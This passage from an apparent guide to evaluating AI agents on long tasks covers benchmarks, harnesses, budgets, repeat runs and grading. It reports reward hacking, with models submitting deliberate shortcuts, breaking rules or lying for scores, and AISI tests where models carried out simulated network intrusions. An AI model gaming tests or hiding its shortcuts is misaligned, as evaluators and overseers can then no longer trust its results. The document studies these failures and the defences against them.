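Human judges are expensive, so Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Agents' Last Exam*. Specialists submitted finished projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks with automatic checks. By June 2026, the collection had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and 150 of the tasks were public. The researchers rejected proposals whose results nobody could check objectively, which excluded most open-ended design work. For example, "Design an RPG game with monsters" would not qualify,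 but rebuilding a particular game would, because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare what happens.

Many of the tasks combine a score with a pass/fail requirement. For example, a plan for a cutting machine gets zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest is. This avoids one weakness of a plain weighted average, which could still give that plan a high score. The invoicing team could likewise give zero to any change that stops old invoices from loading.

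GPT-5.5 in Codex came first, fully passing 24.0% of tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code with 22.0%. GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Runs could last five hours, but only 3.8% reached that limit, so running out of time explains few of the failures. In an analysis of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. For example, a third of the public tasks call for graphical software, but agents often wrote scripts instead. A low score on a long test can therefore mean that the agent lacks knowledge of the field, even if it could work for hours without losing track.

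### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. One of its first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. The network was weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed the second of AISI's early networks.

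AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had done so. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

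| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. Automatic protection was running on the network, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, though it added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

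After 12 successes in 12 runs, the lowest plausible success rate is 78%, but only on this network. Repeating one task shows how reliably a model can do that task, but not how much the result would vary from one company's network to another.

AISI had some warning before any model beat The Last Ones, because it could count how many of the 32 steps each model completed. Zero Energy has no planned route with steps to count. In its published results, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from the same company, always did. Both Astra models now succeed every time, so the test can separate them only by time and cost.

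### Cost and saturation

| Test | What it is best at revealing | Cost of a run | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | How far an agent gets, and when it stalls | $4 to $397 | 48.1%, October 2026 |
| AgencyBench | Whether an agent can use precise corrections | 1.2 to 4.1 million tokens | 56.5% average score, late-2025 models |
| Agents' Last Exam | Whether an agent knows a trade and its software | Usually $3 to $10 | 24.0%, June 2026 |
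| Remote Labor Index | Whether a client would accept the work | The agent's run and an evaluator's time | 2.5%, October 2025 |
| Zero Energy | Whether an agent can reach one distant goal unaided | $168 to $429 | 12 of 12 runs, December 2026 |

The price of a run depends more on the model than on the test. AISI's runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro (The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*). On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full set of tasks cost about $285 with hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. At least 83% of each model's cost went to tasks it never solved. A pass in the third hour cost $708, about eight times as much as one in the first. Li and colleagues calculated these costs without the discounts many providers give for text a model has already processed, so actual bills may be lower.

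Zero Energy saturated at its first use, partly because it is a single task, so a model that learns to do it goes from zero to full marks at once. Agents' Last Exam should last longer because a model that masters accounting still has 54 other fields to learn. But its pass rates may rise quickly, since Sun and colleagues expect progress to speed up once a field has a widely used test that programs can grade.

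Tests with human judges can also stay useful after models match professionals. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare pairs of AI results and convert their choices into a rating that sets the human freelancers at 1,000. A model can score above that, much as a faster program can earn extra credit in Dong and colleagues' method. But somebody has to look at every result. For the month-end accounts, the company could have programs check the totals in every run and ask an accountant to read only a sample of the results that pass.

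## Choosing the harness, the budget and the number of runs

Anyone who tests several models on long, multi-step tasks has to decide which harness to use, when to stop a run and how many times to repeat it. These choices can change a score as much as switching models does, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

### A common harness or the best one for each model

A tester can run every model in the same harness or give each model the harness that suits it best. Using the same harness shows which model does better when everything else is equal, which is what a team needs to know if it wants to replace the model in its existing harness. Using the best harness for each model shows what the model can achieve when set up well. That matters to a buyer choosing between finished products, and to a safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do.

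Using the same harness for every model can favour one of them by accident. In October 2026, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues) compared five models in several harnesses. Two of the models solved the following numbers of tasks, out of 63 from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
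| Pi | 19 | 38 |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is only about one standard error and could be luck. GPT's lead in Pi is more than three standard errors, so the harness clearly affected how far apart the models were. Models also did not always do best in their own developer's harness. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT on any of them.

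The run records suggest why the fit varies. Pi sets no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on one that never finished. GPT usually sets its own limits, so this rarely affects it. OpenHands stops a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, including 48 with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 scored above zero.

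The highest score among several harnesses is partly luck. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 63 tasks, whichever harness it used, its highest score across five harnesses would average about 57%. The tester should therefore choose the harness on one set of tasks and report the score on another.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. Choosing a harness for each model instead of one for all raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by at most 0.14. The gain is small, but a bad match can greatly lower a model's score. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

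A good common harness is therefore one that works reasonably well with every model. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this by expressing a harness's score with each model as a percentage of that model's score in its best harness, then taking the geometric mean across models. They count runs that crash or produce nothing usable as zero. A harness that reaches 90% with each of two models gets 90, while one that reaches 100% and 40% gets 63, compared with an ordinary average of 70. OpenCode scored highest of the four harnesses they compared.

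### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Comparisons in a common harness used to be rare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) looked at nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the study's models in the same harness. The researchers then ran nine models on the nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing test because running it would have cost about $20,000.

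One leaderboard standardised the software around the agent. An agent's harness only has to provide a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The leaderboard's software runs the agent on hundreds of virtual machines, records every call to the model and calculates costs in the same way for every provider. This cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Conditions can still differ because some providers replace a model with another version under the same name, so testers should record the date and the provider.

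Higher spending often brought little improvement. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the most expensive model achieved nothing that cheaper models, or a mix of them, did not. Making the model reason for longer gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Harnesses built for one benchmark usually beat a general harness, including in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software bugs, but the general harness cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons.

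Kapoor and colleagues also report that two agents on the web-browsing test cost $171 and $1,577 but differed by only two points in accuracy. They attribute the difference in cost to the harness, but the cheaper agent used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, so part of it comes from the models. All the models date from 2025, so the rankings are more out of date than the method.

### How much the harness changes the result

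METR has repeatedly checked whether its own simple harnesses make models look weaker than they are. In February, METR (2026) compared them with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's harness in about half (50.7%) of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex in only 14.5%. METR suggests that the commercial harnesses are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

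A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and METR has also found a large difference between harnesses. In November 2025, it estimated a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness and under an hour in Codex, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in its developer's harness, scoring 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in a common harness, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

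Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that the harness hardly matters. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. But these models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so the harness had little room to change the result. It had far more room on Terminal-Bench 4, where no pairing of model and harness solved much more than 60%.

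On an easy test, the harness may affect the bill more than the pass rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with nearly the same pass rate. The invoicing team's tasks are hard, so a sensible plan is to test each finalist both in the harness the team would use with it and in one common harness.

### Agents that start other agents

Some harnesses let the main agent start sub-agents, which work on parts of the task at the same time. Li and colleagues tested this setting in the October 2026 study that included the 40-minute ProgramBench runs. Three coding agents each tried 354 tasks with and without sub-agents, making 2,124 runs that cost about $20,800 in total. The table shows the share of tasks solved for the shortest and longest kinds.

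| Agent | SWE-bench Verified, alone | With sub-agents | LoopsBench, alone | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 71.0% | 71.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 83.0% | 59.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 77.0% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Sub-agents did not help on the short bug fixes and seriously hurt two of the agents. They helped somewhat on LoopsBench, which consists of long chains of dependent coding work. But the sample had only 28 LoopsBench tasks, and Claude's gain was from two tasks to six. The share of individual tests passed, which is less sensitive to a few tasks, showed a similar pattern. Across the four kinds of long task, the average effect of sub-agents rose from a loss of 8.3 points on the smallest programs to a gain of 4.3 on the largest.

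The agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents, and they usually took longer. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing DNA sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it divided the program's commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. It never combined their work, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests. Elsewhere, sub-agents overwrote one another's files.

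A comparison between a group of agents and a single agent is fair only if the tester states which resource both had in equal amounts. Under the same time limit, a group can do much more computation than one agent, so *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measures the length of a run in total tokens. If a single agent had as many tokens as the group, it could use the extra ones for a second attempt.

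### Limits on tokens, time and money

Every evaluation needs a limit, and each kind of limit favours different agents. A time limit favours models that a provider serves quickly. A token limit puts harnesses that resend the whole history with every request at a disadvantage. The amount of work a money limit allows changes with prices, and OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after launch. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but it was among the best for its cost on only one.

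The size of the limit can also change the ranking. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks in speeding up the software used to train and run AI models, with 12 or 24 hours per task. GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 led after half. The order of all six then stayed the same at every later check. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best result still improved in the second half. The typical improvement was only about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%.

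Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using the same total computing time. On the smallest tasks, which each involve a single computation, the best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's score. On whole training or serving systems, it reached only 77.3%. A tester who replaces long runs with several short ones would therefore underestimate agents most on the largest tasks.

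A limit is binding if a higher one would have changed the result. A tester can check this in three ways:

- Count the runs that ended at the limit and see how many of them failed. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of those passed anyway. Even if the other 13 had passed with more time, the score would have risen only from 94.9% to 96.9%.
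- Plot the score against the budget, counting every run that hasn't finished by a given point as a failure. METR does this with tokens. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. A jump at the very end can mislead, because METR's harness reminds the agent to submit its work when the tokens are almost gone.
- Run the test again with a much higher limit. When the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not clearly flatten, METR raised the limit from 8 to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

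A flat curve alone doesn't prove that a limit is high enough. In 51 of the 150 Infrathon runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without progress. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, many passes came only after the first hour. The harness should also tell the agent how much of its budget remains, so that it doesn't plan for two hours when it has 40 minutes.

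### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary from run to run by running each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied when the model was set to always choose its most likely next token.

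They distinguish three measures. The first, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For an agent that solves a task in six of ten runs, the chance that three attempts include at least one success is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. The chance that all three succeed is 20/120, or 17%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

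Suppose model A has a 60% chance of solving each task, while model B always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Their averages are the same, but the other measures differ sharply. The table also includes three real agents: DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2, with figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, and OpenAI's Astra, with figures for 50 computer-use tasks from *cua-speedrun* (2026).

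| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Model B (invented) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Astra | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

Model A would suit the currency change if the team has good tests, because the team can run the agent five times and keep an attempt that passes. The 99% chance that at least one attempt succeeds doesn't help if the team can't tell which one did. For month-end accounts that nobody checks, Model A would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through a year without a failure. Model B would do the accounts correctly either every month or never, and checking the first month would show which.

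METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length.

### More runs or more tasks

Repeating runs reduces only one kind of uncertainty. If the scores vary between tasks with variance B and between runs of the same task with variance W, the standard error of the average over n tasks with k runs each is

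√((B + W/k) / n)

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured a B of 0.143 and a W of 0.040 for a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks with five runs each. These values give the following standard errors.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 9.6 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 8.7 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | – | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.3 points |

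Repeating the same 20 tasks hardly reduces the error, no matter how many times the tester does it, because the tester still doesn't know how the agent would do on a different 20. Running 100 tasks once each, instead of 20 tasks five times each, halves the error.

Repeats are still needed to measure how consistent an agent is. In the same data, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Repeats also help when two models attempt the same tasks, because some of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both and cancels out. Even then, small differences take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis, a calculation of how much data a test needs, for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. According to that analysis, detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs per task, and a gain of one point about 36.

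### What a real evaluation takes

METR describes how it measures a new model:

1. It sets up access and studies how the model behaves. For an open-weight model, it also has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and doesn't store METR's private tasks.
2. It tries the model on a small development set. Here it chooses the harness and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
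3. It moves to a separate, larger test set and starts six independent runs per task, about 1,000 in total, each with a token limit and a time limit.
4. It restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, and repairs faulty tasks.
5. It checks whether the token budget was large enough and whether any run cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, as do METR's staff, and several people review them.

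The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Much of the extra time goes to finding faults that don't show in the scores. In METR's test of Claude Code and Codex, for example, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The evaluator found this by reading the runs in which a commercial harness did much worse than METR's own.

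The invoicing team can do the same on a smaller scale. If it has 24 tasks, it could use four for development and keep 20 for the test. Running three finalists three times on each test task would take 180 runs, or about $1,800 at the sub-agent study's average of about $10 per run. Long runs with the most expensive models can cost far more, but the engineers' time for building the tasks would probably still be the larger expense.

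## Grading long tasks and catching shortcuts

After its 180 runs, the invoicing team has to decide which ones succeeded. Grading a GPQA question only requires comparing one letter with a key, but grading the currency change requires judging a large set of edits. A grader can wrongly reject good work as well as accept bad work.

### Why longer work is harder to grade

A long task has more acceptable solutions than a short one. If there were three sensible ways to do each of the four stages, there would be 81 acceptable versions of the currency change. The tests have to accept all of them, but the person who wrote the tests has probably seen only one. Under pass/fail grading, each added test is another chance to reject a valid solution. If each test has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, ten tests reject about 5% of valid solutions and 100 tests reject 39%.

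Longer work also has more requirements that no test covers. A program can check that a function returns the right total, but it can't easily check whether the documentation would help the next engineer.

A long task also gives an agent more opportunity to pass the tests without building something that works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, and the hidden tests use all three in one query.

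The agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every program size. The gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points on programs of over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

Thinner testing may explain part of this gap. The short tasks had about ten visible tests per thousand lines of code, while the long ones had about one. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together leaves the same gap. Their finding that stronger models had smaller gaps also fits this kind of honest failure. Either way, a team that looked only at the visible tests would think the program was finished.

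### Tests, people and models as graders

| Grader | Main strengths | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Cheap to repeat, and the same standard for every model | Reject valid solutions that differ from the original, and pass faults that nobody thought to test |
| Human reviewers | Judge the whole result, including whether others can maintain it | Disagree with one another, and change their standards over time |
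| Another model | Can read every run, however long the record | Misses faults that people notice, and may repeat its own errors consistently |

Hiding all the tests isn't always practical on long tasks. Desai and colleagues point out that an agent with no feedback would need unrealistically detailed instructions, so most SWE-Marathon tasks have visible checks and keep stricter ones for the final score.

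OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, allows a rare direct comparison between model and human review, although the reviewers judged the benchmark's tasks and not agents' solutions. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents based on Codex then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) being labelled as broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and labelled 249 (34.1%) as broken.

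The two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A model used to review work will therefore probably miss some incomplete solutions. Both reviews examined only the tasks that the same filter had flagged, so neither could find faults in the rest.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't usable

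METR has twice compared automatic tests with a judgment of the whole result. The first comparison, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, attempted them without seeing the developers' tests, and its solutions passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

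METR staff then read 15 of the solutions and judged that the project could not merge any of them into its code without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed every test. All 15 had at least three of the five kinds of fault in this table.

| Fault | In 11 solutions that failed the tests | In 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
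| The agent wrote too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but it was little evidence about the other faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. These are rough guesses, and the projects have unusually high standards. Four solutions is also a very small sample. Even if a project could merge half of the solutions that pass, there would be about a 6% chance that it could merge none of the four.

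The second comparison is much larger. In March 2026, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 items. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 of the human solutions that the projects had originally merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each solution.

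The maintainers accepted 68% of those human solutions. METR attributed the rejections to noise in the maintainers' decisions, so it divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The five models made 475 attempts, of which 265 (56%) passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or about 31% after the correction. Even with the correction, they would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests. METR puts the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate at 35 percentage points before the correction and 24 after it.

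Some of the maintainers' objections concerned style or the project's conventions, and others concerned more serious problems, such as breaking other code or not fixing the bug. The correction is uncertain because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human solutions. If they did, 68% is too high and the corrected rate for the models is too low.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after review comments. The newest model tested is also more than a year old. But the human fixes in this sample averaged only 17 lines, and reviewers can find more to object to in a larger change, so the gap may well be wider on work like the currency change.

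### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One problem is that many tests were faulty. OpenAI audited the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. The tests for one item, for example, import a function named "get_annotation" that the instructions never name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One original fix, for instance, solved three reported problems, but the item describes only one of them.

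The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the items. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some items, so it must have seen those items in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, but the two effects interact, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass tests that reject every other valid solution. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Claude Fable 5's listed score of 95.0% is 475 items, which must include at least 57 of the faulty ones. The score doesn't prove that the model remembered those solutions, since it may have guessed some of them from a project's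 conventions. But a score above the low 80s can't be treated as a measure of skill alone.

Older scores are still useful for large differences. A rise from 20% to 60% is too big for the 82 faulty items to explain, although contamination may have inflated it. OpenAI also says that the benchmark gave a strong signal at first. Differences of a few points near the top mean much less. The remaining 362 items may also be faulty, because OpenAI audited only items that o3 often failed. Most tests that are too easy to pass would be among those 362.

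Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner set of items. Testers who have kept their results for each item could calculate the second score for old models without rerunning them.

Replacing a faulty benchmark does not always solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after the audit described above. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied published solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Replacing that one component of the index raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points, putting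 it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

### How often models cheat

Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting the test or its grader instead of doing the task. Three tests from 2026 measured how often it happens. Desai and colleagues had a language model read all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs and give each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The agent tried a shortcut in 13.8% of the runs, and in 10.2% the work it submitted contained a deliberate one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rates AISI measured in its cybersecurity tests, where nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the newest figures, from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios.

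| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon, June 2026: submitted a deliberate shortcut | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.0%, GPT-5.5 |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, July 2026: broke the rules during a run | 7.8%, Claude Mythos Preview | 14.1%, GPT-5.4 |
| Gray Swan, December 2026: cheated in the scenarios | 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The SWE-Marathon row covers only models with 200 runs. The rows aren't comparable because each test defines cheating differently, but models differ a great deal within each test. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks that how developers train a model matters more. The harness may matter too. In SWE-Marathon, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's analysed failures in an open-source harness and 24% in Codex.

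In December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest cheating rates, but even a low rate can cause trouble over a long run. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at 0.8% of its opportunities, each independent of the others, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Scenarios designed to measure cheating may elicit more of it than ordinary work does, so the real chance could be lower.

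Cheating can make a result unreliable even when the tester detects it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. Counting the cheating runs as failures, METR's usual method, gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

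### Defences against shortcuts

No SWE-Marathon run with a detected shortcut earned a pass. This is encouraging, but the audit could find only shortcuts that left traces, so an undetected one would look like an honest pass. Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds for the same reason. Their defences, together with METR's, suggest the following routine for the invoicing team:

1. Before the test, confirm that the reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. Then have someone, or another agent, try to pass without doing the work, and repair the tests if the attempt succeeds. Desai and colleagues did this for every task and also read the records of a few trial runs.
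2. During the runs, restrict the agent's access to the internet if the task doesn't need it. The instructions should also say which methods are forbidden, since METR believes that their wording affects how often models cheat.
3. Afterwards, combine checks that have different weaknesses. On some SWE-Marathon tasks, programs test how an application behaves and a model tests its interface by using it. The final score is the lower of the two, so a good result on one can't hide a failure on the other.
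4. Flag and read the suspicious runs, as METR does, and have more than one person decide whether to change a score.
5. Read a random sample of the unflagged passes as well. If the team reads 30 and finds no cheating, the true rate among them could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their own rule-breaking as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

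### From a pass rate to a usable-work rate

Suppose one finalist passes 60% of its runs. Reading the records shows that 10% of those passes were hacked, and an engineer rejects 40% of the honest ones. The share of runs that produce usable work is then

60% × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.40) = 32.4%

The usable-work rate depends on what each percentage is a share of. SWE-Marathon's rates are shares of all runs. If the 10% were also a share of all runs, one run in ten would be a hacked pass, only 50% of runs would be honest passes, and the usable-work rate would be 30%.

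The correction can also change which model ranks first. If a second finalist passes 50% of its runs without cheating, and the engineer rejects 20% of those passes, the model's usable-work rate is 40%. The team would do better with this model, even though its pass rate is ten points lower.

Some failed runs may also contain usable work. METR's maintainers checked solutions that the tests had rejected and found valid ones for only one of 27 items, or 3.7%. At that rate, the first finalist would gain about 1.5 points. But 27 items is a small sample, and OpenAI's audit suggests that tests wrongly reject solutions much more often on the hardest items.

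The engineer's verdicts are also noisy. If the engineer would accept only 68% of good human solutions, dividing by 0.68 raises the first finalist's rate from 32.4% to 47.6%. The adjusted rate is better for comparing the agent with human developers, but the unadjusted rate is better for planning because it measures how much of the agent's work the team's own reviewer will accept without changes.

### The case for automatic tests

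There is still a good case for automatic tests. METR notes that they are reusable, run quickly and need no reviewer. A tester can apply the same tests to models from 2024 and 2026, whereas METR thinks maintainers may change their standards as agents write more of the code. Maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the solutions that their own projects had merged, so one reviewer's disagreement with a test is weak evidence that the test is wrong.

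The tests may also measure progress fairly well even when their pass rates are too high. In METR's data, the share of solutions that maintainers would merge grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). This evidence is too weak to show that the tests exaggerate progress.

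The defence is strongest if the tests are equally wrong about every model, and the evidence on that is mixed. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models in METR's study, and rates of cheating differ even more between models. Grading by tests alone would therefore favour some models over others.

To limit how much an engineer has to read, the team can run the tests on all 180 runs, remove the hacked passes and have the engineer review 30 of each finalist's remaining passes, or all of them if there are fewer. In the worked example, a sample of 30 would give the 60% acceptance rate a standard error of about nine points. The standard error of the usable-work rate would be about five points, before counting the uncertainty in the pass rate. The team can also measure how often the engineer rejects good work by mixing in a few of its own past solutions without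 identifying them, as METR did.

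## Turning results into a time horizon

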